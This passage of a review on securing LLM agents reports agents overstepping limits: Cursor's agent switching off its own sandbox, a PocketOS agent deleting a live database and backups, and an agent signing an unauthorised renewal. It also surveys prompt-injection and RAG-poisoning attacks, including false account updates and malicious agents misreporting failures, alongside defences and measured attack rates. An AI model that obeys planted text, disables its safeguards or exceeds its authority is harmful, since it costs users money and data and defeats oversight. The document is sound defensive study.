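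*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system in which a policy lists the permitted tools and the conditions on their inputs, and ordinary code checks every call against it. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes an update after each tool result. Xiang and colleagues object that this model reads unrestricted outside text, so an attacker can target it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy's limits.

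A revised version of Progent deals with much of this objection. It uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies updates that narrow an agent's permissions, but any update that adds a permission needs approval. An attacker who fools the model that writes the updates still can't gain a permission without that approval. Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that only 6% of updates needed approval. Real work might need approval far more often, since Xiang and colleagues cite a count that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy.

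Narrowing a policy can also do harm. Suppose the assistant may pay any account, and after reading the criminal's email the model proposes to allow payments only to 4471. The old policy already allowed that payment, so the change counts as a narrowing and takes effect without approval. Progent would then block the correct payment to 4417 and allow the false one.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a defence that gives outside text less influence. Like the dual-model design, PFI splits the agent in two and gives the trusted part an identifier in place of untrusted text. Further checks guard against misuse of that text in sensitive operations. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and the share of tasks the agent completed securely rose from 27.84% to 55.67%. Xiang and colleagues point out that models struggle to work with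 such placeholders and that some tasks need the hidden information.

*DRIFT* (2025) uses the user's request to derive an expected series of tool calls and a checklist for their inputs. One model judges any departure from that series, and another removes conflicting instructions from the agent's memory. Xiang and colleagues say an attacker may still be able to steer the agent into a series of calls that misleads the judge.

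*AgentArmor* (2025) lets the agent change its plan and looks for forbidden data flows in a record of the agent's messages and tool results. A model traces these flows from the raw text, so it reads the attacker's words directly. *AgentArmor* concedes that stricter control of information flow is better in theory, because its own analysis depends on a model.

### AgentSys and its measured results

*AgentSys* keeps outside text away from the main agent but allows it to choose each step after the last one has finished. When the invoice assistant fetches the email, this happens:

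1. Before anyone reads the email, the main agent lists the fields it wants, such as an amount and an account number.
2. A temporary worker, which is a model with its own separate context, reads the email and fills in the fields.
3. The main agent receives the fields, and the software discards the worker's context.
4. If the worker wants to use a tool that changes something, a judging model first checks the call against the user's request and the list of earlier calls. It doesn't read the email.
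5. If the judge refuses, another model deletes passages that look like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The separation matters because injected text in an ordinary agent's context can influence every later step. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived in the first round and 15.4% when it arrived in the second.

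These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, in percent:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Progent | 63.4 | 47.0 | 7.2 |
| DRIFT | 58.5 | 47.9 | 1.3 |
| AgentSys | 64.4 | 52.9 | 0.8 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of the tasks, as in SecureClaw's test. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, attacks on AgentSys succeeded 4.25% of the time. AgentSys's four developers ran these comparisons themselves, and three of them had also worked on DRIFT. Progent's result is much worse than the 1.0% its own developers report, perhaps because the tests used different models or versions.

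The worker's separate context accounts for most of the protection. Attacks succeeded only 2.19% of the time even with both the judge and the deletion of suspicious passages switched off. When the researchers removed only the judge and cleaned every tool result, the rate fell to 0.18%, but the agent completed just 50.9% of its tasks. In this system, the restricted judge is useful mainly because it avoids unnecessary cleaning, which supports the case for such judges more for their utility than for their security.

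### What a narrow record can still carry

The weak point of AgentSys is the fields that the worker returns. Its developers acknowledge that a text field can carry an attacker's words, such as an instruction after a person's name. According to the paper's abstract, AgentSys validates the returned values against the list of fields, but the software checks only that the reply is in JSON, a standard data format. An automated attacker that refined its text after each failure raised the average attack success rate to 2.06%. The rate in the banking tasks reached 6.94%, or 10 of 144 cases.

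The number 4471 needs no such trick, because it is a valid value for the account field. The main agent's own tool calls don't go through the judge, so nothing in AgentSys would stop the payment.

The judge that Xiang and colleagues propose has a related problem. If an attacker's page supplies the new billing address, the attacker has chosen one of the values in the record. Because the judge's input is restricted, the rest of the page can't influence it, but the judge also can't use the rest of the page to detect that something is wrong.

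They accept that using a model in this role rules out a complete guarantee. They aim to stop low-effort attacks and make the others harder, and they note that human assistants also fall for phishing. This is reasonable when there is no other way to make an agent useful. But without an implementation they can't show how much harder attacks would become, and some may stay easy. At a success rate of 2.06%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

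### Later systems

Several systems published since then build parts of the design. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses a planner that reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions to produce a reference set of actions. A model then judges whether actions outside that set fit the user's intent. *ActGuard* (2026) predicts only which tools are plausible at the next step, before the current step's result arrives, so the agent can still change its route. *ActGov* (2026) describes each proposed call in a structured record and applies fixed rules to that record. Facts in the record that depend on interpreting meaning can only take values from a predefined list.

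*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of restricted feedback. In its system, an orchestrator gives subtasks to several agents, any of which may be malicious. An agent that fails picks its reasons, such as a missing file or a refused request, from a fixed list, and the planner reads nothing else from that agent. The planner can repair the plan using only seven operations, such as repeating a step, adding a step or giving a step to another agent. Code then checks the new plan against the user's permissions and against rules on which agents may receive each other's output.

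An agent can report one or more of 12 reasons, which gives 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible reports, far fewer than a paragraph could express. In the billing example, the agent could report that its instructions contain a wrong address. The planner could then add a step to find the right address and pass it on without reading it.

Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks with hidden obstacles and combined them with 14 attacker goals. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, in percent:

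| System | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 91.4 | 65.0 |
| ControlValve, rules fixed at the start | 54.3 | 30.2 |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3 | 24.3 |
| Kaer | 64.3 | 7.7 |

The last two rows differ only in how agents report failures, so they are the most direct evidence that narrow records help. The fixed list cut successful attacks by about two thirds. It may also have reduced the number of completed tasks, but that is less certain, because the ten-point gap is only 7 of 70 runs, and with GPT-5.6 Terra the version with the fixed list completed slightly more. Both versions completed far fewer tasks than the undefended system. Most of the tasks Kaer couldn't solve needed the planner to learn something at run time, such as where the data was.

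A malicious agent can still make false reports. By claiming that it lacked a capability, such an agent often got its work passed to the agent the attacker wanted. Mallick and colleagues also describe, but did not measure, an attack in which an agent keeps reporting that inputs are missing so that the planner gives it more data. The user's rules and a limit on repairs restrict this attack but don't prevent it.

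Most of the successful attacks bypassed the replanning step. The agent reported success and passed its instructions to the next agent in its output. The researchers therefore added a model that checks each output, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the success rate of such attacks fell from 13.4% to 3.2%. This model reads raw text, which Xiang and colleagues advise against. But it can only accept the output or choose reasons from the fixed list, so fooling it gives the attacker no new influence over the planner. Limiting what a checking model can decide may therefore be enough in some places, even if the model reads hostile text.

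Replanning can also be dangerous when no text is contaminated. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who make a safety check fail, for example by using up a file scanner's shared quota. The agent looks for another way to finish and may upload the file unscanned. When the researchers made such checks fail, agents dropped a protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so the user might notice nothing. In the invoice assistant, an outage of the supplier records could lead the model to take the account number from the email.

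The ARGUS defence attaches each requirement to the action, not to the plan. For example, an agent can upload a file only with proof that the exact file was scanned, regardless of the steps it took beforehand. A third of the 864 runs did not use ARGUS, and all 97 violations occurred in those runs. Checking every action should prevent violations, so the number of tasks the agents finished safely is more informative. When the checks failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the software only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also pointed to safe alternatives. A firm could similarly require the account number on every payment to match its supplier records, even if the agent changed its plan.

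## The case for limiting what an agent can do

If every payment must go to an account in the firm's supplier records, the payment to 4471 will fail even if a criminal's email fools every model in the system. People who favour such limits assume that some manipulation will succeed, and try to limit the damage. OpenAI took this view in March 2026, when it found that the most effective attacks on real products increasingly resemble social engineering and concluded that filtering inputs can't be the only defence. David C's doubt that anyone can fully fix the flaw also supports limits, but the case for them doesn't depend on it. Even if only one attack in 100,000 succeeded, a firm would need to know how much damage that attack could do.

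OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects a few customers to deceive the worker anyway, so software limits how much the worker can refund to one customer and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the agent's position should work under.

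The comparison works well for refunds but less well for secrets. A firm can limit its loss from each deception by capping refunds at $50, but it has no similar way to cap the damage from a leaked contract, and it can't take the leak back. Preventing leaks depends more on which capabilities an agent has at the same time.

### Three capabilities in one agent

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

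- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Willison lists 17 such attacks on commercial products since April 2023, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. The fixes for EchoLeak and ForcedLeak followed the same pattern.

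A vendor can block only the routes by which data leaves its own product. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and the combination may have all three capabilities even if no single tool does. A single tool can also have all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read bug reports that anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes that revealed that code.

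The invoice assistant also has the full trifecta. It has access to the firm's contracts, reads emails from strangers, and can send email and open web addresses. A planted line could therefore get it to upload the firm's other invoices. The trifecta doesn't explain the payment to 4471, though, because money can leave the firm without any private data leaving.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers payments as well. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session, which means a run with a single continuous context:

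- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the firm needs another reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three, so the firm has to restrict one:

| Properties kept | What the assistant does | Drawback |
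|---|---|---|
| B and C | Pays bills, but reads email only from senders the firm trusts | It misses new suppliers' bills, and a criminal who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox still gets in |
| A and C | Reads and answers any email, with no access to the bank account or the firm's records | It can't pay anyone |
| A and B | Reads any email and prepares the payment for an employee to approve | An employee has to be available and pay attention |

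The last option fits the job best. Meta would also let an email agent write to trusted recipients without approval. By the same logic, the assistant could make payments without approval if the payment tool accepted only accounts in the supplier records.

The rule has a gap when an assistant keeps memory between sessions. Suppose the assistant reads the criminal's email in a session with no access to the bank, and saves the note about 4471. A later session reads no email, but loads the note and makes the payment. The first session has properties A and C, and the second has B and C. Both seem to comply, yet the criminal gets the money. The rule works here only if the firm counts the assistant's memory as untrusted input.

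Splitting the work between agents creates a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports on guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud division (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The article recommends that no single component have all three of Willison's capabilities, which would remove most of the risk. But the infection in Lee and Tiwari's data-theft test bypassed this kind of split, so a firm has to assess the combined capabilities of all agents that exchange messages.

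### Checking what leaves

OpenAI reports that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In source-sink terms, the attacker's text is the source and the outgoing request is the sink. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows of fail because the model was trained to refuse. For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in a conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

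OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works for web addresses:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that exist on the public web.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If it finds the address, the agent can load the page or image.
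4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user before opening the address.

Checking whether a crawler has already recorded the whole address can prevent a leak without the software having to recognise a secret. If an attacker gets the agent to add the firm's bank balance to the end of an address, that address almost certainly didn't exist before, so the crawler won't have recorded it. A list of trusted sites is weaker because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, as OpenAI notes, and a listed domain may expire, as one on Salesforce's list had in ForcedLeak. A check of the whole address would probably have stopped that attack.

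Safe Url protects only against leaks through the address. OpenAI doesn't claim that a page which passes the check is accurate or free of malicious instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. Small amounts of data can still get out, and the check helps only in products whose developers use it. The researcher behind the article, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, had earlier found that ChatGPT's apps for Apple's computers and phones lacked a previous version of the check. Such gaps matter because, in ReLeak, Microsoft's own services opened addresses on the attacker's behalf.

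The check will also flag some legitimate links. For example, a supplier may create a separate link for each customer's invoice. No public crawler will have visited that link, so the employee will get a warning about a genuine bill.

### Access that fits the task

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its present task requires. It protects against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. During a routine task, an agent encountered mismatched credentials and, in response, deleted the company's live database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking.

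OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by the worst outcome it can cause before another independent decision is required. At PocketOS, that was losing the database and every copy the agent could reach. For an invoice assistant with no limits, it is transferring the firm's whole balance.

These are the main controls for reducing that outcome:

| Control | In the invoice assistant | What it leaves open |
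|---|---|---|
| Permission checks at each call | The payment tool checks the account and amount every time and refuses anything the policy doesn't list | Payments that fit the policy but not the employee's request |
| Short-lived credentials | The assistant gets a key for one payment to the cleaning company, which soon expires | Misuse before the key expires |
| A separate identity for each agent | The logs name the assistant, and the firm can suspend it without locking out the employee | Harm done before anyone looks |
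| A sandbox | Code that the assistant runs can't reach the firm's other files or programs | Misuse of the assistant's ordinary tools |
| Outgoing-network limits | The assistant can contact the bank and the customer portal but no other address | Data sent through a permitted address |

The SANS and AWS specialists think the most important control is the first, in its default-deny form, where software refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it. They would not rely on a system prompt to limit what the agent shows each user, because someone can get the agent to ignore it. The database should apply the user's permissions when the agent searches, so that forbidden records never reach the model's context.

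Short-lived credentials help most when a criminal steals one and tries to use it later. They help less against prompt injection, because a fooled agent misuses its credentials while they are still valid. Limiting what the credentials permit matters more in that case. OpenAI's guide recommends credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. It also advises firms to keep long-lived credentials out of the agent's context so that the model can't copy them into a message.

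Sandboxes and network limits work only if the agent can't change them. Cursor's agent switched off its own sandbox when the sandbox interfered with its work. PocketOS's backups would have been safer somewhere the agent's credentials didn't give access to, and the SANS and AWS specialists also recommend storing backups this way.

### What a spending cap is worth

Suppose an agent that handles refunds receives 10,000 hostile requests, 1% of them succeed, and the software limits each refund to $50. If every successful request gets the full amount, the expected loss is

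10,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $5,000

With no cap and an average of $2,000 per fraudulent refund, the expected loss would be $200,000. Training the model could also reduce the loss by lowering the attack success rate below 1%. But the firm sets the $50 cap itself, while it can only estimate the success rate, which may rise when an attacker finds a better wording.

The expected loss is a poor guide to the worst case, because the attacks may not be independent. If the attacker sends the same wording 10,000 times, and there is a 1% chance that it works every time and otherwise never works, the expected loss is still $5,000, but the firm could lose $500,000.

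A limit on the total deals with this. If the agent can refund at most $1,000 a day, the firm loses no more than that each day until someone notices. But an attacker can use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting.

Criminals can also get around a cap on each payment by stealing small sums many times. The fake licence that Zscaler found cost $3, possibly for this reason. Total spending therefore needs a cap too, and someone has to look into an unusual number of small payments.

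### Asking a person first

The Rule of Two relies on human approval when a task needs all three properties. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance also recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it.

Limiting what an agent can do is sensible because an agent that has been fooled is unreliable at deciding when to ask the user. In comments to the US government, Anthropic listed several ways to keep users in control, including user approval of an agent's plan and models that pause before high-impact actions. Plan approval lets the user see the plan before the agent acts, but a pause that depends on the model may not happen if an attacker has caused the model to treat the action as routine.

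Approval fails if people stop reading what they approve. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings and false alarms can train people to click through without thinking, and Meta says a design that follows its rule can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. Both points are plausible, and Weizman's remark that everyone trusts the project folder in coding tools fits them, but neither company reports how often this happens.

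Asking for approval less often should help. Suppose the firm makes 200 payments a month and an employee spends one minute approving each. That takes 3 hours and 20 minutes in total but leaves little time to check each payment. If the software asks only about the 10 payments whose account number isn't in the supplier records, the employee can spend 10 minutes on each, enough to phone the supplier, and still finish in half the time.

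The reviewer also needs enough detail to judge the request. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. If the request shows 4471 next to the 4417 on file, the employee can notice the mismatch and stop the payment, which she couldn't do if it only asked "Allow the payment tool?"

Some agents work at night or in the background, when nobody is there to answer. Meta admits that its rule suits these uses poorly, and hopes that other models can eventually do some of the supervising. But an attacker could fool those models too.

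### Stopping an agent and cleaning up after it

When approval fails, the firm has to find the harm and undo what it can. The Five Eyes agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and preventing the agent from writing to those logs. They also advise holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

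OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A key that the assistant has already passed to another service may still work after the firm shuts the assistant down, and work already under way may continue after the firm revokes the key. The SANS and AWS specialists want the software to revoke credentials and block outgoing traffic at the same time, because agents act in milliseconds.

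Detecting the problem may take longer. The same specialists advise recording at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the rules that raise alarms, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security notes that those agents are already running during that month.

Recovering from contaminated memory is harder than recovering from a stolen key. Suppose the criminal's email arrives on the 3rd and someone discovers the false note on the 24th. If the firm has kept earlier versions of the memory, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend for this purpose, it can restore the one from the 2nd, but it will lose three weeks of legitimate notes. If the logs show which email each note came from, the firm can instead delete only the notes that came from the criminal's email, though neither method recovers a payment already made. The firm must also correct the bookkeeping agent's files, because even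 one copy of 4471 left there could be copied back into the assistant's memory.

### What governments advise

In one invented scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Two of the controls above, narrower access and a check on each payment, would have helped.

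A second scenario begins without an attacker. A flaw in how several agents divide their work makes them replan and pass tasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and produce made-up results, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose instructions take over a second agent, and false information and access to private data spread from there. Limits on running time and the number of tool calls might have stopped this before any agent picked the malicious tool.

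The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the invoice assistant, which sees confidential contracts and moves money. But the agencies also recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any, and they describe giving agents more independence in stages as evidence accumulates. The recommendation therefore makes most sense as a starting point. In their conclusion, the agencies put containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. The Canadian edition of the guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), came out in July and was last modified in September.

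The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice in January 2026, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, which NIST numbers AI 800-5, report wide agreement on three points:

- agents bring new security threats;
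- worries about security hold back the adoption of agents;
- the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Wallsten's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists the most frequent concrete requests, including least privilege, separate identities with limited credentials, enforcement by fixed rules, monitoring with a way to undo changes, and more human oversight for riskier actions. OpenAI and the Five Eyes agencies recommend nearly the same controls. This agreement shows what the industry is prepared to support but not how well the controls work, and two of the firms that commented, Amazon and Microsoft, sell agents themselves.

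Later official guidance deals more with what to do after something goes wrong. In October 2026, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes further guidance that CISA issued in December, but it mainly concerns attackers who use AI.

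### Harm within the limits, and the cost of tighter ones

An agent can do harm without exceeding any permission. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that invoices aren't delayed. The firm allows payments to that supplier, and the amount is within the limit. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody authorised the agent to sign one.

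OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. Someone still has to define the task precisely enough for software to enforce the limit. A program can easily check an account number against a list, but deciding whether a payment is an ordinary bill or a new commitment may take interpretation, and a model can get that wrong. OpenAI accepts using a review model for advice on such decisions, but not as the only protection against actions that must never happen automatically.

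A firm's usual procedures can also miss this kind of harm. Wallsten reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that standard definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The firm might not start an investigation, because nobody has broken in.

Tighter limits would prevent more of this harm, but they would also make agents less useful. An assistant that can only visit approved web addresses could not fetch a bill from a new supplier's portal if nobody had added the portal to the list. The software industry group BSA told NIST that fixed rules are difficult to apply to agents because agents switch between tools, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

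Limiting the invoice assistant seems to make it only slightly less useful. If 190 of the 200 monthly payments go to accounts on file, for amounts within the contracts, the assistant can make those without approval. The limits work because paying bills has few correct outcomes, and the firm can list most of them beforehand. An assistant that answers strangers' questions using private files is much harder to limit. Its job requires private data, untrusted content and a way to reply, and a person who checked every reply would redo much of the work.

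*Agent Security RFI*, another reply to NIST, describes two ways the adoption of agents could go wrong. Excessive caution could stall it, or it could go ahead unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Both can happen in one firm because, as OpenAI observes, controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. An employee who finds the approved assistant too restricted may forward her invoices to one that the firm doesn't know about, where none of the firm's limits apply.

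## When the contaminated content is false but gives no orders

A limit on whom an agent may pay doesn't stop it from paying the right person the wrong amount. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop. The request doesn't include the price, so the agent looks it up on a web page where an attacker has inflated it. The payment passes a check on the recipient because the user named Joe herself.

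In their version, the page contains an injected instruction that steers the agent towards a larger amount, but the attacker doesn't need one. If the page lists a $40 bouquet at $90, the agent pays $90.

One reason to concentrate on hostile instructions anyway is that a false price can't make the agent upload the firm's contracts. It can only spoil a task the user has already set, and in this example the attacker gains nothing unless he is Joe or works with him. But the user still loses $50, and when the falsehood is an account number, as with 4471, the money goes to the criminal.

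The five kinds of defence deal with the $90 price like this:

| Defence | What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model has learned to ignore instructions in outside text, and a price isn't one. It might notice that $90 is a lot for a bouquet | The agent pays |
| Screening | A classifier finds no instruction. MELON sees a payment only in the run with the user's request, so it raises no alarm | The agent pays |
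| Separation by design | The quarantined model returns 90. CaMeL's payment rule checks where the recipient came from, but not the amount | The agent pays |
| Restricted review of changes | A validator accepts only the number in the price field, and that number is 90 | The agent pays |
| Limits on actions | A cap of $60 stops the payment, and a cap of $100 doesn't. A person who sees the amount can ask for a receipt | It depends on the cap and the person |

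A firm could tighten the rule in the third row by requiring a trusted label on the amount. That would block the $90 but also the correct $40 from the same page.

The screening system that Ahmed and colleagues built shows how a defence's design can make it miss this case. One of its layers prevents retrieved text from overriding the operator's instructions, and a false price doesn't override them. The researchers list misinformation among the harms they want to prevent, but they count such an attack as successful only if the chatbot's answer breaks a content-moderation rule, which an answer with the wrong price wouldn't do.

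### Two conditions for a successful lie

Most research on false content uses factual questions instead of payments. The system being tested answers from passages it retrieves from a store of text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search has to retrieve it, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. The chance that an attack succeeds is therefore roughly

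P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, if retrieved)

They planted five false passages for each question, in stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million genuine ones. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions respectively. Their comparison with other kinds of planted text shows why both conditions matter. These are the results for the smallest store:

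| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised to force the answer, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false passage | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage that also resembles the question | 96% | 97% |

The store held millions of passages, but its size gave almost no protection because the model receives only the passages that the search returns. False statements also worked better than an instruction, and Zou and colleagues point out that instructions are easier to detect.

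But the system retrieved only five passages per question, and nearly all of them were planted. The 97% therefore measures what a model does when almost everything it has read is false. It doesn't show whether the model could have chosen correctly between true and false passages.

Later work assumed a weaker attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one passage per question. The passage presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information.

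Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested CorruptRAG against four systems that all ran on GPT-5-mini. He used 921 questions and a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and kept only questions for which an ordinary search returned a passage with the correct answer. For comparison, he also planted a plainly written false passage. The table gives attack success rates for questions that each system answers correctly when nobody attacks it:

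| System | Plain false passage, when retrieved | CorruptRAG passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then one answer from ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| An agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten models that read one passage each and debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| A model that writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain passage often failed the first condition. Three of the systems retrieved it for only about 61.5% of questions, so its overall success rate against the simplest system should be about 0.615 × 49.3%, or 30.3%, which is close to the 30.7% Korn measured. The search found the CorruptRAG passage almost every time.

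For the simplest system, the gap between 30.7% and 81.9% is about 51 points. Retrieving the plain passage every time would account for roughly 19 of those points, and the persuasive wording for the other 33 or so, so a firm that only improves its search would leave the larger part of the problem unsolved.

An agent that can look for more evidence is clearly harder to fool. The result for the last system is less clear, because Korn can't tell whether it reasons better or is just helped by having 2,600 genuine passages to outweigh one false one. The debating models did badly even without an attack, giving no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. Under the CorruptRAG attack, at most 21.6% of any system's answers were correct and also warned the user about the contradiction, and Korn estimates the true share is about half that.

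The ability to search again is useful only if the agent uses it. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a test in which one plausible false article appeared at the top of the search results. The accuracy of six frontier models collapsed, and they rarely searched further even though they had unrestricted access to true articles.

Results from Wikipedia may not carry over to a firm's own files. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a document store's subject matter as the main factor in its security, and reports that one published defence that filters out statistically unusual text did poorly on technical documents. *Confundo* (2026) argues that existing attack methods do not show the true risk under realistic conditions.

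### False updates and newer models

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five kinds of planted passage on eight models, with one passage of at most 100 words per question. These are the average success rates across three sets of 100 questions for two of OpenAI's models:

| Planted passage | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injects the answer directly, in the style of an instruction | 94.0% | 54.7% |
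| States the false answer as a fact | 53.7% | 40.7% |
| Supports it with invented experts or institutions | 63.0% | 38.0% |
| Names the correct answer and explains it away | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Presents the false answer as an update (CorruptRAG) | 84.3% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the instruction-style passage much better than GPT-5.2, but was almost as easy to fool with a false update. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can reject a plain falsehood by comparing it with what it learned in training, but can't use that knowledge to tell whether a fact has changed since. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

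The invoice assistant is in a worse position than these models were. In training, they might have learned the answer to every question they were asked, but no model has learned the cleaning company's account number, and "we have changed our bank" is the kind of update that is hard to reject.

A comparison of defences in the same study supports this. The table gives average success rates for the false update:

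| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 77.0% | 51.7% |
| Reword the question before searching | 82.3% | 73.7% | 49.3% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical (InstructRAG) | 24.3% | 29.3% | 14.3% |
| Filter out passages that conflict with the others or with the model's knowledge (TrustRAG) | 71.7% | 61.0% | 36.3% |
| Weigh the passages against the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | 6.3% | 65.0% | 48.7% |
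| Answer from separate passages and vote (RobustRAG) | 21.7% | 18.0% | 10.7% |

AstuteRAG was the best defence for GPT-5.2 but nearly useless for DeepSeek-V4. It compares retrieved text with what the model already knows, so even with GPT-5.2 it would be of little use for a question about an invoice.

Some of these rates are probably too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every response that contained the false answer, including any that mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the effect of this using Llama 3 and 100 questions from one of the same sets. With TrustRAG on, 60 responses contained the false answer, but a model judge found that only 11 endorsed it. Without a defence, the figures were 60 and 35. TrustRAG may therefore protect better than the table suggests.

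Dahal and Xiong also contradict the result for sceptical instructions. In their test, a warning about unreliable evidence raised the number of false answers the model endorsed from 35 to 61. The prompts and models differed, so the results could both be right, but a firm shouldn't rely on such a warning without testing it on its own system.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG was the most consistent defence in the comparison. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, an earlier paper with the same first author as the bouquet example, designed it to keep a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the genuine ones. In its simplest form, it works like this:

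1. The software retrieves, say, ten passages and asks the model the question ten times, showing it one passage each time. The model can reply that it doesn't know.
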